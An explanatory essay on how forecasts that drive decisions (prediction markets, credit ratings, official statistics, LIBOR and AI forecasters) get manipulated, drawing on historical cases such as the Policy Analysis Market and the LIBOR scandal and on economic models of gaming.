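# Manipulation of forecasts that drive important decisions: markets, ratings, official statistics and AI

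## What counts as manipulating a forecaster?

The Policy Analysis Market was a US government project to forecast political and military instability in the Middle East by letting the public bet on it. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded it from 2001. On 28 July 2003, about a month before trials with outside testers were due to begin, two senators denounced it at a press conference. Wyden and Dorgan (2003), in *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference*, asked why terrorists would not go online and place bets, either to mislead American authorities about their plans or to raise money. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day. In the announcement, DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), the agency's director listed manipulation by adversaries among the challenges the programme had faced.

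The same worry arises wherever people act on somebody else's estimate. A bank prices a loan partly by the borrower's credit rating, a government raises pensions in line with a price index, and a firm may now ask an AI system how likely a supplier is to go bankrupt. From here on, a *forecaster* is any person, market, agency or machine that issues estimates others act on, including ratings and official projections. Its *influence* is how much a change in the forecast changes what decision-makers do. The *stakes* are what an interested party gains if the forecast moves in its favour. *Manipulation* is a deliberate act meant to make a forecast, or the record people judge it by, differ from what the best available evidence supports.

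A manipulator can gain much more from the decision a forecast influences than from any bet. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked on the Policy Analysis Market, recalls in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that its designers limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. That is too little to finance much terrorism, but if the price had led a commander to move guards from one embassy to another, an attacker would have gained something worth far more than the winnings. The more heavily commanders relied on the price, the more the attacker would have gained. Hanson says the designers began laboratory experiments on price manipulation at the very start because so many people had raised the problem.

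### Three places to attack

A forecaster uses evidence to produce an estimate, and someone makes a decision based partly on it. Later, the event happens or doesn't, and someone records the outcome. A manipulator can target the evidence, the forecaster, or the event and its record.

British universities offer many applicants a place before their final school exams, based on grades that teachers predict. The teacher is the forecaster, the offer is the decision, and the exam result is the outcome. *Input manipulation* means distorting the evidence (or, in a market, the trades) on which the forecast is based. A pupil does this by handing in coursework that an older sister wrote, which leads the teacher to make an honest but wrong prediction. *Capture* means biasing the forecaster through payment, ownership, appointment or threat. Even if the coursework is genuine, a head teacher who wants good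 admissions figures can do this by making it clear that generous predictions help a teacher's career. *Outcome manipulation* means changing the result itself, for example by correcting the answers on the exam paper after the pupil has left the hall, or by changing the mark in the exam board's database.

People change events all the time, so outcome manipulation should cover only cases where someone changes an event for the sake of the forecast or a bet on it. A goalkeeper who lets in a shot because he bet on the other team has manipulated the outcome, but a pupil who works harder to reach a predicted grade has not. Bribing the university's admissions officer is corrupt, but it is outside this subject because it doesn't interfere with the forecast.

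Where the attack happens also affects who is likely to notice it. A forecaster whose inputs are manipulated is a victim and has good reason to look for the fraud. A captured forecaster has reason to hide the manipulation, or is too frightened to report it, so someone else has to check. Outcome manipulation can make an honest forecaster look incompetent or a bad one look good.

Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, point out that no US statute defines manipulation, and that courts and scholars have struggled for decades to separate it from aggressive but legitimate trading. They divide it into three kinds: information-based (spreading falsehoods), trade-based (buying or selling to move the price) and action-based (affecting the event or how the contract settles). In the terms used here, the first two are input manipulation and the third is outcome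 manipulation. They don't include capture, probably because a market price has no author to bribe, unlike ratings, statistics and AI forecasts, which have authors or at least owners.

### How four kinds of forecaster work

A **prediction market** sells contracts on yes-or-no questions. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens by a fixed date and nothing if it does not, while a "No" contract pays $1 if the event does not happen by then and nothing if it does. When "Yes" trades at 60 cents, people commonly take the chance to be about 60%. *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes this convention for markets with plenty of trading. The reasoning is that traders buy the contract they expect to profit from. Someone who puts the probability at *p* expects to gain *p* − *c* dollars by buying "Yes" at a price of *c* dollars. A trader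 who believes 70% expects to make 10 cents on every 60-cent contract, so they buy "Yes" and push its price up. A trader who believes 50% prefers "No" at 40 cents, which has an expected payout of 50 cents, and buying it pushes the price of "Yes" down. Trading slows when the money on the two sides balances.

Losers pay winners, so well-informed traders tend to make money from ignorant ones. But someone with more money to spend can move the price further, and the price doesn't show why they traded. When the contract's date arrives, the exchange uses a *settlement source*, the price, report or body that determines which side gets paid. These markets were an academic curiosity for years. According to the Congressional Research Service, exchanges registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, listed an average of five new event contracts a year between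 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. Macey and Enriques put the 2025 trading volume on such exchanges above $25 billion.

A **credit rating** is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full and on time. The borrower may be a company, a government, or a legal shell that holds a few thousand mortgages. Moody's, S&P and Fitch dominate the business. On S&P's scale, AAA is the top grade, BBB− is the lowest that counts as "investment grade", and D means default. One step, such as from BBB to BBB+, is a *notch*. A rating is mainly a ranking and does not commit the agency to a stated probability, so it is harder to score than a market price. Analysts study the borrower's accounts, often including figures that investors never see, and a committee votes on the grade. Until around 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Today the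 borrower usually pays for its own rating, and investors can see the grade for free.

An **official statistic** begins with a definition. In most countries' figures, an unemployed person is someone who has no job, could start one soon, and has recently looked for work. A statistics office surveys a sample of households, weights the answers so that the sample resembles the population, fills in missing replies, removes the usual seasonal swings, and publishes the result on a date it announced in advance. It revises the figures as late information arrives. For inflation, the office collects prices and weights each one by the product's share of household spending. Finance ministries and budget offices use these numbers to project growth, tax revenue and debt.

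Official statistics also have two roles. The inflation figure is both an estimate that pension funds and unions act on and the record used to judge everyone else's inflation forecasts. A minister who forces the statistics office to publish a lower number has therefore captured one forecaster and manipulated the outcome against which all the others are judged.

An **AI forecaster** is an AI system that people ask for probabilities or predictions. (Older writing uses "AI oracle" for a system that only answers questions.) Most current ones are built on a large language model. In training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text in a vast body of writing. Further training rewards answers that human raters or automatic checks prefer. Because the training text ends at a certain date, the software around the model usually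 searches the web or a private database for newer information. It adds what it finds to the *prompt*, the text the model works from, which also contains the question and any standing instructions from the developer or customer. The model generates some reasoning and then a number. Some systems repeat the process many times and average the results.

An AI forecaster therefore receives evidence both in training and when somebody asks it a question, and an outsider might try to plant evidence at either point. The company that trains the model has a different kind of access, because it chooses the training data, decides which answers to reward and can write standing instructions that users never see.

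### Error, inside knowledge and forecasts that change events

A forecast that turns out wrong is weak evidence of manipulation. If a contract trades at 60 cents and the event does not happen, the price may still have been right, since four in ten such events should not happen. Judging a market's accuracy requires looking at many contracts. Of those that trade at 70 cents, about 70% should pay out. Markets can fail this test even when no one manipulates them. Macey and Enriques describe a "favourite–longshot bias", in which contracts on unlikely events cost too much and contracts on near-certainties cost too little. They cite an analysis that found this bias in more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a large US exchange.

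The economist Charles Manski showed that treating a market price as a probability requires assumptions that need not hold. Suppose that every trader is sincere, has the same budget and spends all of it on whichever side looks cheap. At 60 cents for "Yes" and 40 for "No", a given sum buys 1.5 times as many "No" contracts as "Yes" contracts. Each "Yes" needs a matching "No", so the market balances when 60% of the traders are buying "Yes". The price then shows little more than that 60% of traders put the chance above 60%. If those traders all believe the chance is 65% and the rest believe it is 10%, the average belief is 43%.

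A forecast that turns out to be right can still have been manipulated. If a borrower bribes an agency for a better rating, and the economy then booms and the borrower repays in full, the rating was still manipulated because the evidence available when the agency issued it did not support it.

Insider trading is harder to distinguish from manipulation, and the senators' complaint in 2003 mixed the two. Suppose a market offers a contract on a particular attack, with "Yes" at 5 cents, the starting price in an example Wyden gave at the press conference. A plotter who buys "Yes" to profit from secret knowledge is engaged in insider trading. This improves the forecast, because the purchase raises the price and so gives anyone watching a true warning. (If the winnings are the motive for the attack, it is outcome manipulation too.) A plotter who wants to keep the attack hidden has to buy "No" at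 95 cents, which is manipulation because the plotter is paying to make the forecast worse. Forty of those contracts cost $38, all of which is lost once the attack takes place. It is disputed whether the Policy Analysis Market would ever have listed such a contract. *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, lists the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack among the planned offerings. Hanson says the claim about bets on individual terrorist attacks is false, and that the Arafat and missile items were colourful examples in the faint background of a sample screen.

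US regulators distinguish insider trading from legitimate trading by where the trader's information came from. *Opening Statement of U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Chairman Michael S. Selig* (Selig, 2026), which was testimony before Congress, includes a speech by the CFTC's enforcement director, David Miller. Miller defines insider trading in prediction markets as trading on important non-public information, or passing it on, in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted it. Contracts on sports injuries are open to both manipulation and insider trading. A player could injure an opponent in order to collect, which is manipulation. A team trainer who already knows of an injury could trade on it, which is insider trading if the trainer owes the team confidentiality. Miller rejects the argument that insider trading is acceptable because it reveals information. Macey and Enriques hold that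 trading on superior information usually improves a prediction market's only product, its price, though they too would enforce existing rules against breaches of confidence. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a trade can make a price more accurate and still breach the trader's duty to an employer.

The law professors Todd Haugh, John Holden and Matthew Turk sort recent cases along similar lines in *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). A US serviceman made more than $400,000 by trading on classified plans to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the Super Bowl, a 21-year-old timed rehearsals of the national anthem from outside the stadium and reportedly made over $50,000 betting on its length. Both knew more than the people they traded against, but only the serviceman misused information he had been trusted with. As the professors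 describe them, neither case involves manipulation. Heating the official thermometer at a Paris airport to win a weather bet would be manipulation, and French authorities are investigating whether somebody did that with a hair dryer.

Their most awkward case is that of George Santos, a former congressman who reportedly traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. If he had already made up his mind, his trades gave the market accurate information. If he bet first and then decided whether to attend based on his bet, he manipulated the outcome. The trading records could look identical in both cases. Intent is part of the definition of manipulation, and price data alone rarely reveal it.

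A forecast whose publication changes the chance of the event is a *performative forecast*, and it can have this effect without anyone meaning harm. A pupil whose teacher predicts a top grade may get more attention and so earn it. In 2003 DARPA's director asked whether traders would keep taking part in a prediction market once US authorities used it to prevent attacks. If a high price leads guards to stop an attack, "Yes" pays nothing, and the traders whose bets provided the warning lose their money. A performative forecast becomes manipulation only when somebody deliberately moves it away from the evidence, for instance by announcing that a sound bank is about to fail in the hope of starting a run on it.

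## Why does the temptation grow as a forecaster gains influence?

Anyone tempted to manipulate a forecast has a sum to do. Manipulation pays when

stakes × change in the decision > cost of the distortion + expected penalty

Here, "stakes" means how much the manipulator gains from each unit of change in the decision. The decision changes by the shift in the forecast multiplied by the forecaster's influence. The expected penalty is the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a $10 million fine with a 1% chance of detection counts as $100,000.

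Suppose a company owes $500 million and its lenders charge 0.2 percentage points less for each notch its credit rating rises. Going up a notch would save it $1 million a year. If it could gain that notch by misstating its accounts, at a total cost of $700,000 including the expected penalty, the scheme would pay for itself within a year. If lenders gave ratings half as much weight, the notch would save $500,000 a year, and a company looking one year ahead would leave its accounts alone. The company's honesty and the rating agency's skill are the same in both cases, and only the weight lenders give the rating has changed.

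As a forecaster gains influence, people can gain more by manipulating its forecasts, but influence alone doesn't make manipulation harder, riskier or more expensive. The number of people who stand to gain also grows, and an attempt requires only one of them to decide that it's worthwhile.

### LIBOR, where the bets outgrew the loans

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was for decades the world's main benchmark for short-term interest rates. Each morning, a panel of large banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow without collateral for periods ranging from overnight to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Understanding the Libor Scandal* describes how the calculation agent discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. Lenders used this average to set interest rates on variable-rate loans. A bank could submit an estimate without having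 borrowed anything that day, so LIBOR was a forecaster in the sense used here. The panel banks also stood to gain or lose money depending on the forecast.

Much of that money was in interest-rate swaps. In a typical swap, one party pays a fixed rate on a notional sum and the other pays LIBOR on it, but the sum never changes hands. A trader who receives three-month LIBOR on $10 billion therefore wants LIBOR to be high on the day the payment is set. Each extra basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) adds $250,000 to that payment.

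A single bank could not move the rate very far. The dollar panel had 16 members in 2005, according to Money and Banking's *Eclipsing LIBOR*, so about eight estimates remained after trimming. A bank whose estimate was among them moved the average by an eighth of whatever it added. Adding two basis points would have raised LIBOR by a quarter of a basis point, worth $62,500 to the trader with the $10 billion position, who only had to message a colleague. *Reforming LIBOR and Other Financial Market Benchmarks* (Duffie and Stein, 2015) reproduces messages that investigators found at Barclays. In February 2006 a trader wrote to the employee who submitted the bank's rates, opened with "Your annoying colleague again", and asked for a high one-month rate and, if possible, a low three-month one. Groups of traders at several banks coordinated to distort the rate further.

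Banks had another reason to lie. The administrator published each estimate under the bank's name, and during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 a high estimate suggested that other lenders no longer trusted the bank. Some banks therefore reported lower rates than they were paying. The forecast influenced the bank's own creditors, so the bank's survival could depend on it.

Duffie and Stein, who had helped to lead an international review of benchmarks after the scandal, compare the bets on LIBOR with the lending behind it. In a sample covering 40 to 45% of banks' unsecured borrowing, new three-month loans came to about $1 billion on a typical day, in 25 to 30 transactions, with only a handful on the quietest days. Swaps that paid three-month dollar LIBOR had a face value on the order of $100 trillion, or 100,000 times as much. Those swaps had built up over years, but even one day's trading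 in dollar LIBOR derivatives, at about $1.15 trillion, was roughly 1,000 times the day's lending. If the lending were doubled to allow for loans outside the sample, the day's trading would still be more than 500 times as large.

The gap opened because the two markets grew for different reasons. London banks introduced LIBOR in 1969 to price loans to international borrowers. It suited banks making variable-rate loans because it rose when their own borrowing costs did. Most swap traders only wanted to bet on the general level of interest rates, or to insure against changes in it, and had no use for the part of LIBOR that reflected the risk of banks failing. They used LIBOR because so many others did, which meant they could find a counterparty quickly and paid a smaller margin. Each newcomer made LIBOR swaps more attractive to the next. Trading swaps didn't require lending to a bank, so the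 bets could multiply even as the lending between banks that LIBOR measured was shrinking. Heavy trading also helped manipulators directly, because it let them build up enormous positions easily.

Banks could still have manipulated LIBOR if it had been based on real transactions instead of their estimates. Suppose it had been the plain average of $1 billion of actual loans a day. A bank that borrowed $100 million of that at ten basis points above the going rate would have overpaid by $25,000 over three months. Its loan, a tenth of the day's total, would have raised the average by one basis point. The bank would then have gained $250,000 on a $10 billion swap position, ten times what it overpaid.

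The temptation also depends on the expected penalty. Traders who put such requests in writing presumably did not expect to be investigated. After the investigations, a dozen financial firms paid a total of more than $9 billion in fines, by Money and Banking's count. Gandhi, Golez and colleagues (2018), in *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement*, examined banks' submissions from 2001 to 2012 and found patterns consistent with two motives, profiting from trading positions and appearing creditworthy. The evidence was stronger for banks that regulators later punished. It disappeared for all banks after the investigations began in 2010, although the incentive to profit from swaps remained. Banks probably tightened their internal controls in the same years, so fear of fines may not fully explain the change, but it is what we would expect if a higher expected penalty makes manipulation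 less tempting.

### What gaming does to the evidence

The calculation so far has held the forecaster's influence fixed. But people who suspect manipulation trust the forecast less, which reduces its influence and therefore the reward for manipulating it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models where this process ends.

One of their applications is university admissions. Suppose a university wants to match each scholarship's size to the applicant's true ability, *e*, but sees only a test score, *x*. With nothing at stake, the score would equal ability. Applicants also differ in gaming ability, *g*, for example because some have access to coaching that raises scores without teaching anything else. The university awards *b* times the score plus a constant, so *b* is the score's weight, or influence.

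An applicant who inflates the score by an amount *a* receives an extra *ba* in scholarship. The model puts the cost at *a*²/(2*mg*), so each further point of inflation costs more than the last. The applicant stops when the reward for one more point, *b*, equals the cost of one more point, *a*/(*mg*). That happens at *a* = *mbg*, and the university therefore sees

*x* = *e* + *mbg*

The number *m* is the same for all applicants. It is higher when scores are easier to inflate or when the scholarship matters more to applicants.

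Gaming is a problem mainly because applicants differ in how well they can do it, so a high score may come from either a very able applicant or a very well-coached one. If everyone had the same gaming ability, all scores would rise by the same amount, and the university could subtract it by adjusting the constant.

To put numbers on this, let *e* and *g* be independent, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the scores is then 1 + *m*²*b*². A statistician who predicted ability from scores by ordinary regression would give the score a weight of 1/(1 + *m*²*b*²). In equilibrium the university uses exactly the weight that suits the data it gets, given how much gaming that weight provokes:

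*b*(1 + *m*²*b*²) = 1

When *m* is 1, the solution is *b* = 0.68. When *m* is 10, it is 0.20. With these variances, the share of the variation in ability that scores explain equals the weight *b*, so it falls from 68% to 20%. If nothing depended on the scores, they would explain all of the variation.

One applicant is a unit above average in ability and average in gaming, while another is average in ability and a unit above average in gaming. When *m* is 1, the abler applicant scores 1 above the average and the other scores 0.68 above it. When *m* is 10, the abler applicant still scores 1 above the average, but the other now scores 2 above it and ranks higher. The effect of gaming only about triples when *m* rises tenfold, because the university trusts the scores less.

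*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) showed that as stakes rise, people's behaviour reveals more about their ability to game a measure and less about how they would act with nothing to gain. It also showed that giving more observers access to the data can make it less informative for those who already had it. Suppose landlords begin to check a credit score that only banks used before. Borrowers have more reason to game the score, so it becomes less informative for the banks. The landlords have no reason to consider that loss, just as someone buying one more LIBOR swap had no reason to consider how it added to the temptation to manipulate the rate.

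The general idea is much older. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the same decade that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort whatever it is meant to monitor. By his own account, his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He noted that people in Chicago suspected the vote counts, which had elaborate safeguards, but trusted the census, which had few. He thought they were right, because jobs and money had long depended on the votes and hardly anything had depended on the census. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies Goodhart's idea to algorithms that predict defaults or score consumers for credit.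 Frankel and Kartik's model adds a rate of decay to these laws. In the model, "collapse" is too strong a word if decision-makers adjust, since the scores still carry some information even at *m* = 10.

### Trusting the number less, and sticking to it

Decision-makers who don't adjust do far worse. In the example, the university's average squared error, once it has set the constant correctly, is

(1 − *b*)² + *m*²*b*⁴

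The first term is the error from ignoring part of the real differences in ability, and the second is the error from letting differences in gaming affect the awards. A university that ignores the scores and gives everyone the same scholarship has an error of 1. If it takes the scores at face value, with *b* = 1, its error is 1 when *m* is 1 and 100 when *m* is 10.

| How the university uses the score | Weight, *m* = 1 | Error, *m* = 1 | Weight, *m* = 10 | Error, *m* = 10 |
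|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes it at face value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Equilibrium | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Someone who studied the scores before anything depended on them would take them at face value, since a weight of 1 was correct then. A law or contract that requires people to use a number in full has the same effect, because it stops them from discounting it even if they all know they should.

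Learning from experience does not always lead to the equilibrium either. Suppose the university starts at full trust with *m* at 10, and each year refits its rule to the previous year's applicants. The first year's scores are nearly worthless, so the university cuts the weight to 0.01. Applicants then have little reason to game their scores, so the next year's scores look excellent and the university raises the weight to 0.99. The weight keeps swinging between these two values. If the university adjusted in smaller steps, the weight would settle at the equilibrium of 0.20.

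The last row of the table shows Frankel and Kartik's main result, that the university can reduce its error below the equilibrium level by committing to a smaller weight. Cutting the weight from 0.20 to 0.16 raises the loss from ignored ability from 0.64 to 0.70 but lowers the loss from gaming from 0.16 to 0.07, so the total error falls from 0.80 to 0.77. A small cut generally helps because it makes applicants game less, which improves the data. The equilibrium weight is already the best one for the existing data, so moving slightly away from it would barely raise the error even if the data stayed the same.

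An improvement of 0.03 is modest, but the gain can be much larger if the worst candidates also try hardest to game the system, which is plausible for online sellers who buy fake reviews of shoddy goods. In the most extreme such case that Frankel and Kartik consider, the equilibrium is barely better than ignoring the data, and the committed rule is close to perfect.

The promise is hard to keep because the university will regret it every year. Once applicants have responded to a weight of 0.16, their scores are good enough to justify 0.28. If the university secretly switched to 0.28 after the scores were in, it would cut its error from 0.77 to 0.72. But if applicants expected 0.28 and gamed the scores accordingly, the error would rise to 1.12, and the university would do better to ignore the scores. It benefits from the lower weight only if it leaves some good information unused and applicants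 believe that it will.

Competition makes this harder still, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores misprices its loans and loses good borrowers to its rivals. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to end up at the equilibrium. A large search engine or a government agency has a better chance of holding to a smaller weight, since people are gaming its own rule and it doesn't have to match anyone else's. Frankel and Kartik also suggest shifting weight towards whatever is hardest to manipulate. A credit score might rely more on the length of a person's borrowing history and less on how much of their credit limit they are using this month.

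Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised, and no one has measured *m* for LIBOR or for any other forecaster discussed here. The model also treats all gaming as waste, but a university may want to encourage preparation for the test if it teaches applicants something useful. If the knack for passing tests also helps people pass their degrees, *g* is part of what the university wants to know. In some settings, gaming destroys no information. When abler people always find it easier to raise their scores, the ranking will still be right even if everyone inflates their score.

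### When a better metric attracts more gaming

In Frankel and Kartik's model, making a number harder to manipulate lowers *m* and so always reduces gaming. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that it can backfire when the number sets prices, such as wages or the terms of a loan. If most of the variation in the number originally came from its gameable part, making it somewhat harder to game increases gaming, because people's trust in the number rises faster than its exposure to gaming falls.

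A simple example, much cruder than their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender's score adds together a borrower's true reliability and something the borrower can game, such as how tidy their bank account looks on the day they apply. Both vary by the same amount across borrowers, but the score multiplies tidiness by 3. Tidiness then accounts for nine-tenths of the variation in scores, so lenders sensibly give the score a weight of only 0.1. A unit of effort spent on tidying raises the score by 3, which improves the loan terms by 0.3.

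Now the lender reforms the score by cutting the multiplier from 3 to 1. Half of the variation in the score now reflects reliability, so lenders raise its weight from 0.1 to 0.5. A unit of tidying adds only 1 to the score instead of 3, but it improves the loan terms by 0.5 instead of 0.3. Borrowers therefore have more reason to tidy their accounts than they did before the reform, even though the score is less exposed to gaming. Further reform eventually reduces the reward, but the multiplier has to fall below one-third before the reward is smaller than it was at the start.

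The reform may still have been worthwhile. If every borrower responds by tidying to the same extent, lenders can subtract the average effect, and the resulting score measures reliability much better than the old one did. The drawbacks are that borrowers waste extra effort and, if some are better at tidying than others, part of the gain in accuracy is lost. A rise in attempted manipulation after a reform may even mean that people have started to take the number seriously.

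Gans and Kominers also show that partial reform never backfires in this way when scores are used to fill a fixed number of places. A university that fills 100 places from the top of a ranking awards all 100 however much it trusts the test, so greater trust doesn't increase the reward for gaming. The reward depends only on how many rivals an applicant can overtake with a given effort, and so on how far that effort moves the score relative to the spread of scores. In the lending example, a unit of effort moves a score by 0.95 standard deviations when the multiplier is 3, but by only 0.71 when it is 1. The reward for gaming therefore falls, and it keeps falling as the multiplier is reduced further.

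Many of the forecasts people rely on influence prices or payments rather than allocate a limited number of places. A better rating lowers a borrower's interest rate without displacing another borrower, and an inflation index directly sets pension increases. For these forecasts, a partial reform that restores public confidence could attract more manipulation than the discredited number did. Both of Gans and Kominers's results are theoretical, and it is an open question how often real metrics start out bad enough for reform to backfire.

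### When influence need not hurt

A forecaster can become much more influential without becoming a better target for manipulation if the cost of distorting its forecasts rises at least as fast as an attacker's gain from doing so.

Whether manipulating a benchmark is profitable depends mostly on the size of the market beneath it, though also on how an administrator turns the day's trades into a benchmark. In the example of the bank that deliberately overpaid for a loan, raising the average by one basis point cost $25,000. If the lending market had been 300 times as large, the bank would have had to overpay on 300 times as many loans, at a cost of $7.5 million, far more than a $10 billion swap position could justify. This was part of the case for the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, or SOFR, which has since replaced LIBOR in new dollar contracts. SOFR is based on overnight loans backed by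 US government debt, a market where Money and Banking put daily trading at several hundred billion dollars. Traders can still place enormous bets on SOFR, but a manipulator would have to counter a far larger volume of genuine borrowing to move it.

The expected penalty can also grow with influence, since journalists and regulators pay more attention to a number that affects trillions of dollars of contracts. With LIBOR, that attention took years to develop. The Barclays messages that Duffie and Stein reproduce go back to November 2005, newspapers reported suspicions in the spring of 2008, and investigations began in 2010.

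High stakes can also bring in opponents. Every swap has two sides, so whenever a manipulator gained from a false LIBOR, somebody else lost the same amount. Those losers did little to protect the rate, probably because each lost too little. Suppose the trader with the $10 billion position had 100 counterparties, each with a $100 million swap. Moving the rate by one basis point for three months would earn the trader $250,000 and cost each counterparty $2,500. That would not pay for an investigation, even if they noticed the loss. Most of them also had no seat on the panel, so they could not submit an honest estimate.

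The result is not much better if the opponents are also manipulators. When one trader wants LIBOR higher and another wants it lower, their efforts may partly cancel out, but they won't necessarily be equal on any given day, and the remaining error depends on who has the larger position or the more cooperative colleague. Where each person distorts a separate number, as with test scores or credit scores, opposite distortions don't cancel at all. In Frankel and Kartik's formula, the loss depends on how much gaming ability varies between people, and it would be just as large if half of them were trying to lower their scores.

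Opponents protect a forecast when they can make money by moving it back towards the truth. To do that, they need some idea of the right number, a way to act on it, and a reward that grows with the size of the distortion. Victims of a false LIBOR had little of any of these. Traders in a prediction market are better placed, since they can bet against any price they think is wrong.

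## Can money push a prediction market's price, and for how long?

Anyone with enough money can briefly move a prediction market's price. How long it stays there depends on how other traders respond. Robin Hanson expects them to respond so strongly that the possibility of manipulation makes prices more accurate on average. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he addressed the worry that coal and oil interests would gladly lose money in a market on climate change if a misleading price helped defeat clean energy laws. He replied that traders with that motive would be good for the market.

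### How a manipulator's losses could pay for accuracy

Informed traders profit from people who know less, so if everyone in a market is careful, there is little money to be made and few people research the question. A manipulator trades for reasons unrelated to how likely the event is, and so should lose money on average to anyone who knows the odds. The chance to win that money gives other people a reason to research how likely the event is.

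Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, add a manipulator to the economist Albert Kyle's model of share trading. The manipulator has a target price and minds more the further the price is from it. The other traders are unsure what the target is. On average, the target has no effect on the price, because traders allow for the push they expect. Greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate, because the unpredictable part of the push raises informed traders' profits and so attracts more of them.

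A standard version of Kyle's model shows the arithmetic. A dealer sees only the total of everyone's orders and sets the price at the best estimate given that total. If the dealer expects a manipulator to buy 30,000 contracts, the dealer subtracts 30,000 before reading anything into the rest. Let σ*ᵥ* be the typical gap between what a contract is really worth and its price before trading, and σ*ᵤ* the typical amount of trading that nobody can predict. If *N* traders know the true worth, each expects to earn

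σ*ᵤ*σ*ᵥ* / (√*N* × (*N* + 1))

and the price's average squared error is σ*ᵥ*²/(*N* + 1).

Suppose the gap between a contract's price and its true worth is typically 20 cents, and finding out the true worth costs $1,000. With 10,000 contracts of unpredictable trading, one informed trader just breaks even. If a manipulator raises that to 50,000 contracts, four informed traders can cover their costs, and the squared error falls from a half to a fifth of its level before trading. If no new informed traders arrive, the error stays at a half, so the whole benefit comes from people who research the question because there is now more money to be made.

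A particular purchase can still move the price. If the dealer expects the manipulator to buy 30,000 contracts and he buys 50,000, the extra 20,000 look like informed buying and the price rises. Hanson's claim is about the average across all occasions when someone might want to manipulate the price, including those when nobody does.

The argument also requires other traders to know the likely direction of the push, so that they can correct for it. They must have enough money to take the other side and be willing to risk it. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), the working paper behind the 2009 article, assumes that traders care only about their average winnings and don't mind risk. Research must also be able to uncover the truth in time. Hanson calls the result a reasonable presumption, not a guarantee.

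Aggarwal and Wu (2006) were more pessimistic about the stock market. In their model, people looking for information compete for shares, which makes it easier for a manipulator to trade, so attracting more of these people can make prices less accurate. The effect of manipulation depends largely on whether other traders see a manipulator as someone they can easily profit from or as someone who may know something.

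### Manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested in 2006 whether traders could manipulate the price of an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one of the two wrong amounts and the rest knew the other, so their combined information identified the right one. The experimenters then promised some traders extra money if the median price was high. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) report in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that the other traders knew which direction these traders would push the price and allowed for it, and the manipulation failed.

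In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* (2008), Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who could see the prices but not trade, and asked them to forecast the asset's value. Some traders earned a bonus that grew with the share of observers who guessed a particular value. These traders tried to move prices, but the experimenters found no evidence that the observers' forecasts got worse.

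In both experiments, manipulators bore their own trading losses. A terrorist or a large company might not care about them, so Deck, Lin and Porter designed a manipulator who didn't. This player knew the asset's true value, held a third of the market's cash, and earned money only when forecasters watching the market bet on the wrong outcome. Each of the eight ordinary traders had a signal that was right two-thirds of the time. In two sessions without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the price justified by all the signals combined was 0.69 and 0.59. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. Forecasters in that session did no better than chance, and the inexperienced ones did worse.

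The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods in which they were active, while ordinary traders lost 9% on average. Hanson and Oprea, by contrast, argue that manipulators lose money to other traders. It may have helped these manipulators that they alone knew the true value.

Deck and colleagues deliberately tilted the experiment in the manipulator's favour and ran only one session of each kind, so their result shows that manipulation can succeed, but not how often it would. They also found that observers could protect themselves by watching the list of offers to buy or sell, as the most successful forecasters did. Manipulators took part in 57% of the trades but posted only 22% of the offers, so the list still contained useful information when the price did not.

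None of these experiments tested the central step in Hanson and Oprea's argument, which is that traders will do more research when they can profit from a manipulator's losses. The traders in the experiments received their information free and could not buy more.

### Racetracks and elections

The economist Colin Camerer tried to manipulate bettors at American racetracks, where a horse's odds depend on its share of the money bet. He placed large bets on particular horses and cancelled them before the race. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, say that he cancelled after about 12 minutes and that the effect on the odds vanished within about 20. The final odds were almost identical to those on similar horses that he had left alone. Cancelling a bet takes its money out of the pool, so the odds return to their earlier level unless other bettors have followed.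 Camerer showed that they hadn't followed, but he didn't test whether they would have bet enough on other horses to offset a bet that stayed in place.

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied attempts to move election odds over more than a century. New Yorkers bet openly on elections between 1880 and 1944, and in 1916 they wagered about $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party operatives took part, and newspapers sometimes accused them of betting to make their candidate look stronger. Rhode and Strumpf found 19 accusations of outright manipulation. In presidential races where Democrats were accused, the Democrat's price jumped by about 12 points, then fell back towards its old range within days. When they added state and city races, prices were still above their old range five days later. But an accusation is weak evidence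 of manipulation, and we can't know what the odds would have done otherwise.

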